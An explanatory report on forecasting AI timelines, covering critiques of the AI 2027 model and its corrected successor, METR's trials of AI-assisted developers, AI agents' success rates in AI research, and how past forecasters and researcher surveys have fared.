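Titotal read the code as well as the write-up and found that two inputs had no uncertainty. Every simulation started from exactly 15 minutes, although METR's measurement has wide error bars, and every superexponential run used exactly 10%. Leaving out uncertainty was more serious for the 10%, which is among the most influential numbers in the model. Lifland gave it a range in an update a month or two after publication.

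The "exponential" case also grew faster than exponentially over time, because step 4 speeds up every curve, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. In the second method, the forecasters sped it up again by lowering the doubling time from 4.5 months to about three when AI reaches the RE-Bench target. The half of the probability assigned to this case therefore did not rest on a plain continuation of the trend.

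Step 4 also contained an outright bug. The model multiplies the pace of algorithmic research by a factor *V*. At the start *V* is 1.1, meaning that AI makes this research 10% faster than it would otherwise be, and with Lifland's inputs it reaches 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives. Let *s* be the share of the required progress made so far, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. The published code calculated

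V = 1.1 × (8.5 / 1.1)^s.

In a backcast, *s* is negative, so *V* drops below 1, as if AI had been slowing research before 2025. Titotal calculated that the model implies current AI progress is 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic estimated in the write-up that AI assistance had made algorithmic progress 3–30% faster.

Lifland had meant to apply the formula only to the part of *V* above 1:

V = 1 + 0.1 × (7.5 / 0.1)^s.

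| Share of required progress made | *V* in the published code | *V* as intended |
|---|---|---|
| −25% (the past) | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| 0% | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 25% | 1.83 | 1.29 |
| 50% | 3.06 | 1.87 |
| 75% | 5.10 | 3.55 |
| 100% | 8.50 | 8.50 |

The two formulas give the same values at the start and end, but in between the published one gives AI far more influence over the pace of research. The model then averages *V* with a factor of 1 for computing power, which halves the effect in both versions. Correcting the formula delays the median by about nine months.

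This was a verification failure, because the code did not do what its author intended, but a validation test exposed it. Comparing the code with the write-up would not have been enough, because the write-up was too imprecise to show which formula was right. A failed backcast doesn't show how to repair a model. Titotal calculated that the published formula could match the past only if the final speed-up were 1.17, which would almost eliminate AI's contribution. Lifland's correction keeps the speed-up at 8.5, and no observation supports either number.

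The write-up of the second method fits a curve to past RE-Bench scores and concludes, with 80% confidence, that AI will reach 1.5 between early 2026 and early 2027. The simulation never used this result, although the RE-Bench step looked like the most empirical part of the method. Instead, the simulation drew the date from ranges the forecasters had entered by hand: September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland, and August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic. Titotal at first called this a falsehood, then withdrew the word because the ranges did appear in a table. He still thought the write-up led readers to believe the simulation used the curve.

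*AI 2027* included a graph of the time horizon rising steeply, but Lifland confirmed to titotal that the simulation model had not produced the curve. According to the caption, each doubling got 15% easier, while the simulation used 10%. Alexander and Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, both shared versions of the graph with new AI models added and presented the match as support for their forecast, though Kokotajlo added that it was far too early to call. The match can't validate the simulation because the curve came from outside it.

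### The authors' reply

Lifland and his colleagues replied at length in late 2025. They had offered a bounty for criticism and paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. They conceded the bug in the speed-up formula and apologised for the graph, in which they had since found a separate bug. They agreed that the RE-Bench step had little point and said this was partly due to a rushed deadline. They also accepted that the write-up explained too little, and added a warning that the forecast relies substantially on intuition.

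Fixing all the problems the two critics raised, and a few smaller ones, moved the first method's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The median wait from publication in April 2025 nearly doubled, from 28 months to 55. The authors call corrections of this size normal in a young field. They may be right, but if so, the next model will probably need corrections too.

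They rejected most of the other criticisms. They now think the 45% weight they gave superexponential growth was too low, mainly because of the argument from infinite horizons, which they had doubted in April. If a finite amount of effective compute is enough to build an AI that beats people at coding tasks of every length, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. They agree with titotal that the data so far are not strong evidence for this. The argument also doesn't show that the acceleration starts at horizons of minutes or hours, which is what matters for a date in the next few years.

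Titotal had also objected that the starting horizon does not affect when the superexponential curve reaches infinity. The authors answer that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, not with time. That reading of the curve is coherent, but the code treated the two inputs as unrelated, so a user who changed only one got nonsensical results without any warning.

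The authors report that, in the backcast, the corrected formula makes the superexponential curve fit past time horizons much better and the exponential curve fit the earliest ones worse. They attribute the better fit largely to luck, since they had not run this test before publishing. They also point out that the published graph showed higher horizons for 2025 than the model's central path did, so the new results would have looked like stronger support if the graph had used the right curve. This has held up so far. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* later found that horizons had kept pace with a central path from the model and fallen below the published graph.

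They also defended the model's complexity. If they left out a factor such as AI's effect on research, they would have to adjust for it by intuition, and an equation at least lets critics see the adjustment. Titotal's critique is good evidence for this, because he found a nine-month error by running the formula backwards, which he couldn't have done with an intuitive estimate.

The underlying disagreement is about how good a model has to be before people act on it. Titotal holds that it needs strong theory or a good fit with existing data, and he would prefer plans that work under extreme uncertainty. The authors reply that people can't avoid relying on some forecast. A student deciding whether to go to law school is betting on how long lawyers will be in demand, and ignoring AGI amounts to assuming that it is far off. They argue that judgement aided by even a flawed model is better than judgement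 alone, and compare their work to the war games that armies run about Taiwan.

A flawed model can also make forecasts worse if people trust its date more than they would trust a guess. In 2025, Lifland's personal median for the superhuman coder was 2030, later than either method in his own model gave, because he suspected that the model had unknown flaws. He now thinks this adjustment brought his date closer to the truth. His co-author Kokotajlo, by contrast, has moved his dates later because a newer model's results conflict with his intuitions, and nobody will know for years whether that made them more accurate.

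### The December 2025 model

The team, called the AI Futures Project, then replaced both methods with a single three-stage model, presented in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). The first stage ends with an "automated coder", an AI that can replace an AI company's whole coding staff. The second ends when AI also matches the best human researchers at choosing and interpreting experiments, a skill the team calls research taste. The third follows AI systems as they improve themselves. The team still uses METR's time horizon to set how much progress the first stage requires. It says that only some of the inputs rest on data and the rest are intuitive guesses.

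With every input at its central value and superexponential growth, the old model had put the superhuman coder in January 2027. The new one puts it in December 2031. The authors break down the five years roughly as follows:

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI before the superhuman coder arrives | 2 years |
| Revised values for various inputs | 1 year |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
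| Computing power for experiments as a limit on research | 1 year |

The bug that titotal's backcast exposed explains part of the first row, but most of it has other causes, such as the old model's assumption that further software improvements never get harder to find. Only 0.6 of the five years comes from slower progress in METR's 80% horizon than the authors expected. They say better modelling changed their views more than new evidence did.

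The random draws in a simulation vary the inputs but keep the rule fixed, so they can't reflect the chance that the rule is wrong. Lifland adjusts for that chance by hand. His model's median date for the automated coder is late 2030, but he moves his own median to mid-2032 and extends the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085.

The dates depend mainly on the doubling difficulty growth factor, *d*, a revised version of the old 10% figure. It measures how much effort each doubling of the time horizon takes compared with the one before. A value of 1 means exponential growth, and anything lower means superexponential growth. If effective compute grows at a steady rate and the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months if *d* is 0.90, after 56 months if 0.92, after 90 months if 0.95, and never if 1.

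METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that in the new model this factor alone can move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Kokotajlo reports a smaller effect with his own inputs: switching to exponential growth moves his date from 2029 to 2034. If he also uses the recent doubling time of about four months, the date becomes 2030. A reader who set *d* to 1 on the model's public website got 2042.

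Lifland's central value for *d* is 0.92. Much lower values, such as 0.7, fit the past badly, but the data don't narrow the range further, so he relied on his sense of how much harder long coding projects are than short ones. He first estimated the relative difficulty of different doublings without checking what his estimates implied for the curve. This is a good habit, because a modeller who sees the resulting date can adjust the inputs, even unconsciously, until it looks reasonable. His estimates implied that the curve accelerates too much at short horizons, but he kept the curve because he found no equally simple one that fitted his intuitions better.

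The December model improves on its predecessor in most respects. It has been tested more thoroughly, and anyone can change its inputs on the website and see how the dates change. But the sensitivity analysis shows that the predicted date of the automated coder depends heavily on a number that nobody has measured. The later stages are even less well validated, because no AI has yet replaced an AI company's researchers. Kokotajlo calls the model the best available for that process but says he trusts it even less there than on timelines.

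METR's own model is simpler, with 8 inputs instead of 33, which makes it easier to understand and leaves fewer places for errors. Its date of about 2032 for 99% automation of AI research only weakly confirms the larger model's 2031, because the milestones differ and the METR researcher who built it had already studied and summarised the larger model. Similarly, the December model's output isn't independent evidence for someone who has already counted METR's time horizon as evidence for an early date.

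METR's researcher suspects that the time horizon is too poorly defined to determine *d*, and would rather use direct estimates of how much AI speeds up the people who work with it. Kokotajlo would also prefer to extrapolate the trend in this speed-up, if there were a good study for every six months of the past few years. But the AI Futures Project has conceded that its own estimate of the speed-up in early 2025 was too high, because it guessed the figure before METR published an experiment that measured it.

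## Does evidence from real work agree with the test scores?

Evidence from real work agrees with the test scores that AI is improving quickly, but it shows AI completing much less work unaided than the scores suggest. Many analysts give it more weight than benchmarks because an employer has to take the work as it comes, whether or not a program can grade it. But real work is harder to measure, because nobody can see how the same project would have gone without AI. Each kind of study handles this problem differently:

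| Kind of evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trials | Whether AI changed the speed of the work in the trial | They are small and slow, and people may refuse to take part |
| Company data | How much people use AI and how often it succeeds | The tasks change along with the tools |
| Economy-wide statistics | Whether output, jobs or revenue have changed | Many other causes affect them, often after long delays |
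| Laboratories' reports on themselves | What unreleased systems contribute to AI research | Outsiders can rarely check them |

### The trial in which AI slowed programmers down

The best-known trial is now mainly of historical interest. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran it for METR, the group that developed the time horizon measure. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* reports how 16 developers completed 246 tasks between February and June 2025, in mature software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Random assignment kept them from saving the easy tasks for AI, so a difference in average time should reflect the tools.

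Developers in the study took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they still thought it had cut it by 20%.

The confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so the true effect may have been tiny. The trial also covered only people who knew their code very well, and they probably had less to gain from help than newcomers would.

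On METR's test suite, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% time horizon of about an hour, which seems hard to reconcile with a slowdown. But the people METR timed for that suite were new to the code. The standard of success was also different. METR (2025) reported that when an AI agent attempted a small set of tasks from the trial, its code often passed all the tests but very rarely passed manual review.

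The trial is a poor guide to the tools of late 2026, because Claude Opus 4.6, released a year after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, has a time horizon about twelve times as long. But the result about the developers' beliefs is still useful. If experienced programmers can be wrong about whether a tool speeds them up at all, a survey of how much faster people feel is weak evidence of a speed-up.

### Why METR couldn't repeat the trial

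METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. Its 2026 update gives these raw results, with those of the first trial for comparison (METR (2026) calls them an unreliable signal):

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, original developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
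| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later intervals are consistent with no effect. METR still thinks AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year before, partly because of what the participants said. It also thinks the raw results understate the benefit, because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take AI two hours and a person twenty.

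Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI, and AI saves 10% of the time on seven of them and 80% on the other three. Across all ten, AI cuts the total from 20 hours to 13.8, a saving of 31%. If the developer keeps those three tasks out of the trial, the trial will show a saving of only 10%, even if it randomises the other seven perfectly.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably drove away some people who would have accepted the conditions for more money. Some developers ran several agents at once or worked on something else while waiting for one, so they struggled to say how long a task had taken. One developer didn't finish any of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI.

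A different problem could make the benefit look too large. Some developers said they now chose tasks that suited AI. Saving a lot of time on a task they would otherwise have skipped is worth less than saving the same amount on essential work.

METR is considering several new designs. More people might comply with short, intensive experiments that pay better. Giving everyone fixed tasks would stop them from holding tasks back, but they would no longer work on their own projects, which was the original trial's main attraction. METR could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. Developers would then be less selective about which tasks they submit, but even more people might refuse to join, and the trial would be worse at detecting small effects.

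The developers' reluctance to work without AI is some evidence that they find it valuable, but it doesn't show that AI makes them faster, because the developers in the first trial also valued AI while it was slowing them down.

### Does more activity produce more output?

Company data cover many more people than a trial can, but they often count activity rather than finished products. He et al. (2026) found that pull requests (proposed changes to a shared program) reached 2.09 times their baseline at one firm. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases by only 30%.

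Several things could explain such a gap. People still have to review and test the code, so work may pile up at that stage. Developers may put more changes into each release, so counting releases would understate the gain. Or some of the extra code may not be worth much.

OpenAI's data show a similar contrast. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports that in October each of the company's researchers ran agents for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. The company's models improved much less. They have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). That is only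 17% faster than the 14 points a year Epoch AI estimates for the frontier since late 2024.

This comparison could miss a recent acceleration, because its average starts in August 2025, while most of the increase in agent use came after May 2026 and research takes time to reach a finished model. But it does show why agents' working hours are not a reliable measure of progress. OpenAI warned in September that overall progress probably wouldn't rise as fast as its counts of code and experiments. It also noted that its researchers were running more experiments partly because they had more computing power.

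### How often do agents succeed at AI research?

The shortest timelines depend on AI automating AI research, so success rates on that work are more relevant than general productivity. OpenAI publishes the most detailed figures. Its September report used an AI classifier to estimate, from records of researchers' sessions with coding agents, how long each task would take a person and whether the agent succeeded. The success rates exclude sessions with unclear outcomes. More than half of the successful tasks estimated at four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

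The first two rows below show the updated rates for work without human intervention, from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. The other two rows apply METR's logistic curve for time horizons to those rates, using task lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of the two ranges.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
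| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

For October, the odds of success are 0.46/0.54 = 0.85 at the shorter length and 0.35/0.65 = 0.54 at twice that length. Each doubling of length therefore multiplies the odds by 0.63, which gives a slope of log₂(1/0.63) ≈ 0.66, compared with about 1.0 for March. The curve became flatter because the agents' odds of success improved more on long tasks than on short ones.

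The same two pairs of success rates therefore support very different accounts of progress. The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, which is fairly close to METR's recent trend. The 80% horizon barely moved. Both horizons are uncertain because each curve has only two points, and the 80% values are especially uncertain because they lie far below the shortest tasks in the calculation.

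In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses the 80% threshold and puts the horizon at 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous or impossible requests, and at nine minutes inside Google. He says benchmark-based estimates are 33 and 41 times as long.

A factor of 33 implies a benchmark horizon of nearly nine hours, which is extrapolated from capability scores. METR's measured 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview was about three hours, or 11 times Naam's figure for OpenAI. The possible tenfold gap between METR's timings and a specialist's could alone explain most of that difference. But OpenAI's October agents were newer than Mythos Preview, so comparing models of the same age would probably give a factor larger than 11. Naam's claim that benchmark hours are not hours of real research is well supported, but the factor of 33 is much less certain.

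The right success threshold depends on the claim. Delegating a task can be worthwhile even at a 50% success rate. But fully autonomous research, Naam points out in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, would require AI to complete many tasks in a row. If each of ten tasks independently had an 80% chance of success, all ten would succeed only 11% of the time. Agents can do better if they notice failures and try again, but OpenAI's researchers told the company that work that seemed finished often contained mistakes that people had to correct.

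The average also combines kinds of work with very different success rates. Agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor training runs, 35% of requests to launch them and 25% of requests to write code for running finished models. If researchers delegate more of the work that agents already do well, the average rises even if the agents don't improve. For example, if monitoring rose from 20% to 60% of requests and writing code for running finished models made up the rest, the average would rise from 36% to 57%. OpenAI acknowledges that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of its reported gains. But it also says researchers are delegating more high-level work, which could make the reported gains understate the agents' improvement.

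People still supply most of the important ideas. OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the core ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, researchers who work on initial training said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent, and one credited Codex with key insights.

### Is AI speeding up research at Anthropic?

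According to Anthropic's index of how much of its work AI does, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so their judgement affects the result. Naam notes that in the same data, AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of tasks but completed none autonomously.

Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly automate nearly all of it by the end of that year. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments should revise plans that assume long timelines if AI substantially automates more than 50% of AI research. That is a sensible kind of trigger, but 50% on Anthropic's index might not meet it, because "leading" a task under human supervision is still some way from automating it.

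The pace of progress is a more direct measure than the share of tasks. In its November report, METR attributed most of Anthropic's roughly twofold speed-up to AI. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. Staff told METR that AI mostly acts as an assistant and that fully autonomous contributions play a smaller part.

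The finding was a surprise and did not favour sceptics. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" set in its own safety policy. METR also judged that Anthropic's public August risk report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

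In informal polls, staff estimated that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence. In May it had criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in an earlier risk report, partly because of the survey's small sample and how its questions were framed (METR (2026)).

Even if the staff were right, a 12-fold gain in some of their work could be consistent with a twofold gain for the company. If AI speeds up a share *f* of the work by a factor *S* and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole process becomes

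1 / ((1 − f) + f/S)

times as fast. With *S* = 12, the result is 2 when *f* is about 55%. The remaining 45% would then hold everything else back, and even infinitely fast AI on the first part would raise the overall speed-up only to 2.2. To go further, AI would have to take over more of the process, such as choosing experiments or checking results.

METR is cautious about its own estimate because the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. Naam thinks much of the acceleration in Anthropic's public record came from catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who attribute much of it to faster growth in spending and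 other inputs. That doesn't necessarily contradict METR, because a company can spend more on experiments or staff without speeding up the growth of its training compute.

Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company redacted details from METR's report because they were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it access to their models, which it also uses in its research.

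### Can the loop sustain itself?

AI can speed up AI research without setting off runaway growth. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss in a July note for METR, models how AI may accelerate AI research and whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain the acceleration.

A simple version of the problem has two quantities. Suppose each doubling of AI capability lets AI do *k* times as much research, while the next doubling requires *m* times as much research as the last. Each doubling then takes *m/k* times as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months and *m* is 2, the value of *k* decides what happens:

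| *k* | First four doublings (months) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 12, 16, 21, 28 | Progress slows |
| 2 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | Progress stays exponential |
| 2.5 | 12, 9.6, 7.7, 6.1 | Progress accelerates and would become infinite after 60 months |

This table leaves out growth in spending, chips and staff. Enough growth could speed up progress even in the first case, though progress would slow again once that growth ended. A new tool could also double the pace once and then add nothing more. METR's finding that Anthropic is moving twice as fast therefore doesn't show which row is closest to reality.

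Naam estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. He published this in September, based partly on OpenAI's data up to July, and says he could be wrong because forecasters have often underestimated AI. Garicano and Imas reach a similar conclusion from research spending. Noahpinion reports in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* that they found AI progress has accelerated while each unit of progress has become more expensive. They conclude that ideas are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely. In the table, however, ideas become twice as hard to find with every doubling even when progress explodes. Rising difficulty stops the loop only if it outpaces the growth in AI's contribution.

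The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is more optimistic about that contribution. He compares AI research to mathematics, in which models went from unreliable addition in 2023 to a claimed solution of a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. He expects models' persistence and wide knowledge to help them find many easy improvements in AI. The comparison is weaker where research depends on experiments, because a program can check a formal proof immediately, but testing a new training method may require a large and expensive run. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, including in computing power for experiments. It isn't confident in this conclusion, though, and it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the investigation.

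### Weak AI or slow adoption?

If AI has had little effect on the economy, it may be because it can't do much of the work or because firms haven't put it to use. If AI could save 40% of the working time in every firm, but only 5% of firms used it fully, the economy would save 2% of its working time. It would save the same amount if AI could save only 4% and half of all firms used it fully. These cases look the same in statistics on total output, although the technology is ten times as useful in the first.

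In his keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that deployment depends on more than capability, and that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. On this view, proponents can't assume that a new capability will quickly have large economic effects, which also means that sceptics can't treat small effects as proof that AI is weak.

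Looking at people who have already adopted AI helps separate the two explanations. The median OpenAI researcher used about $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, at the company's public prices. Yet those agents completed only a quarter of the requests for code to run finished models, which slow adoption can't explain. Some of the limits therefore come from the technology, or at least from how well it handles OpenAI's systems.

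Revenue growth, by contrast, suggests that businesses find AI products useful, since they keep buying more of them. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annualised rate of eightfold in 2026. But revenue also grows when existing tools reach more customers, so it is a poor measure of how fast the tools are improving.

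The age of the evidence also matters. OpenAI's success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35% in seven months, less time than many studies take to go from data collection to publication. Sceptics who cite the 2025 slowdown as a description of current tools are relying on models that their makers have since replaced several times. But if proponents dismiss every disappointing study as out of date, no result can count against their claim. Newer tools may well reverse an old finding, but only new measurements can show that, and METR's attempt left even the size of the benefit unclear.

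Economic statistics are especially weak evidence against forecasts that automated AI research will lead to AGI. In those forecasts, the decisive progress happens inside a few companies before most other firms have changed how they work. Narayanan himself makes this exception, saying his framework holds unless something like recursive self-improvement causes a sudden break.

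## How accurate have forecasters of AI been?

Twentieth-century forecasts of human-level AI were much too early, while most forecasts of measurable AI progress since 2025 have been too late. Sceptics usually cite the older forecasts and proponents of short timelines cite the recent ones, but neither record is good evidence of when AGI will arrive.

### The early failures

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted another founder, Marvin Minsky, as saying that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average human in three to eight years, though Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years,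 or perhaps ten.

The first two deadlines passed decades ago without anything close to such a machine. Hinton's five years ended in 2021. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the website AI Forecast Ledger, counts his claim that radiologists would be obsolete as a miss. His forecast was much narrower than the other two, and it failed even though AI became good at reading some kinds of scan, because radiologists do more than read scans.

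A list like this exaggerates how bad forecasters were, since people mostly repeat bold predictions that failed. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tried to be more systematic in *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012). They used a collection of 257 statements about the future of AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. They reduced each date to a single year, using the midpoint for ranges. More than a third of these placed human-level AI about 15 to 25 years ahead. They also reported that experts' dates looked much like those of non-experts, and like those of predictions that had already failed.

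This comparison covered only the predicted dates, because nobody can score a forecast's accuracy before its date arrives. Critics sometimes cite it as a finding about accuracy. For example, Breezy Scroll's *AI researchers suggest a 5% probability of human extinction* reports that 2012 research, presumably this paper, found experts' long-term predictions no more accurate than the public's.

The comparison of experts with non-experts was also faulty. In 2016 Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, pointed out that the published data did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column for how each person arrived at their prediction, and counted only the entries marked "expert authority" as experts, so an expert who reasoned from a model would have counted as a non-expert. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this had probably happened. The mistake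 invalidates their evidence that expertise makes no difference, but it doesn't show that experts forecast well. The clustering of dates at 15 to 25 years doesn't depend on that column.

### What surveys of AI researchers measure

A survey puts the same question to everyone, including people whose answers would never make a headline. The poll described by Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence around 2040–2050 and a nine in ten chance by 2075. AI Impacts then surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences, and its four rounds so far gave these results:

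| Survey | Respondents | Even odds of high-level machine intelligence | Years away | Even odds of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

In AI Impacts' surveys, the expected wait for human-level AI fell by 27 years over an eight-year period, with most of the change after 2022, contrary to the common joke that it is always twenty years away. The numbers of respondents come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Most of the dates come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest survey, which AI Impacts published in September 2026.

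The last column is a serious problem for anyone who quotes the others. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the 2023 survey by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and separately when they could do every occupation. The 69-year gap between the two dates makes little sense under these definitions. It was still 56 years in the 2024 survey, and the researchers say they don't know why it is so large. Sarma and colleagues suggest that full automation also requires economic deployment, but respondents were asked when machines could do the work, not when employers would adopt them.

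Many respondents probably pictured different things when they read "task" and "occupation", and neither answer can be treated as their considered view. Sarma and colleagues note that framing the question differently can move the date by 10 to 15 years, even with the same definition. In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, Grace (2022) called her own headline figure of 2059 biased because it left out the labour question. News reports that give only the earlier date have the same bias.

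Analysts also have to turn thousands of partial answers into one curve. As Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains, they first fit a probability distribution to each person's answers and then combine the distributions, and both steps require judgement. Suppose that three researchers give these chances of high-level machine intelligence:

| | By 2040 | By 2045 | By 2050 |
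|---|---|---|---|
| First researcher | 90% | 95% | 97% |
| Second researcher | 40% | 45% | 50% |
| Third researcher | 5% | 10% | 15% |
| Mean | 45% | 50% | 54% |
| Median | 40% | 45% | 50% |

Analysts can defensibly average the probabilities, which gives even odds by 2045, or take their median, which gives even odds by 2050.

Survey results also depend on who replies. For the 2024 survey, AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published in 2023 at one of six venues, and about 10% replied. If half of those invited expected human-level AI before 2042, and they were twice as likely to reply as the rest, they would make up two-thirds of the respondents. AI Impacts checks for such bias, but it doesn't know the opinions of people who didn't reply. The sample probably also contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to. These researchers have seen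 the newest systems but also have a financial interest in them, so their absence could make the survey less informed or less biased.

A much smaller poll in October 2026 found far shorter timelines. Cybernews asked 103 researchers when AGI would arrive, according to Playtech's Romanian-language report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The poll defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Of the respondents, 22.3% said it already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. Together, 66% thought AGI was already here or would arrive within five years, yet 52.4% of respondents also said that reaching it requires a fundamental breakthrough. The poll is too small and too loosely sampled to show that the profession as a whole has changed its mind since 2024,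 though the events of the past two years have probably changed some researchers' minds.

### Since 2025 most forecasts have been too slow

The surveys also ask about nearer milestones, and one of those forecasts was badly wrong. Todd reports that the median researcher in the December 2024 survey expected AI to solve an unsolved mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed to have solved one. Full validation may take years, but Todd points out that by October AI had also solved hundreds of less famous open problems. His own estimate of a 7% chance by the end of 2027 was also far too low.

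Todd's article scores several groups of forecasters on the 18 months to October 2026. Many of the forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel puts monthly questions to computer scientists, economists and technologists, and compares their answers with those of the public. Todd joined it in August 2025. The main results are:

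| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics problems) | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming problems) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026. Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
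| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| GDP and employment | Most forecasters: no large effect by now | No large effect |

On the first two measures, Todd's forecasts were higher than most of the panel's but still much too low. Models had passed his end-of-2026 figure for FrontierMath by the end of 2025, so Epoch AI's corrections to the benchmark in June 2026, which raised scores, don't explain his miss.

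One way careful forecasters went wrong was to predict that time horizons would grow at an older, slower rate. When the Forecasting Research Institute opened its survey on 20 April 2026, the record time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3. Growing from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in the remaining 8.4 months would take about 1.2 doublings, or one every seven months, which was METR's original long-run rate. Doubling every 4.2 months, close to the rate since 2023, would have given six hours, the same as Todd's forecast. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added a model with a horizon of about three hours.

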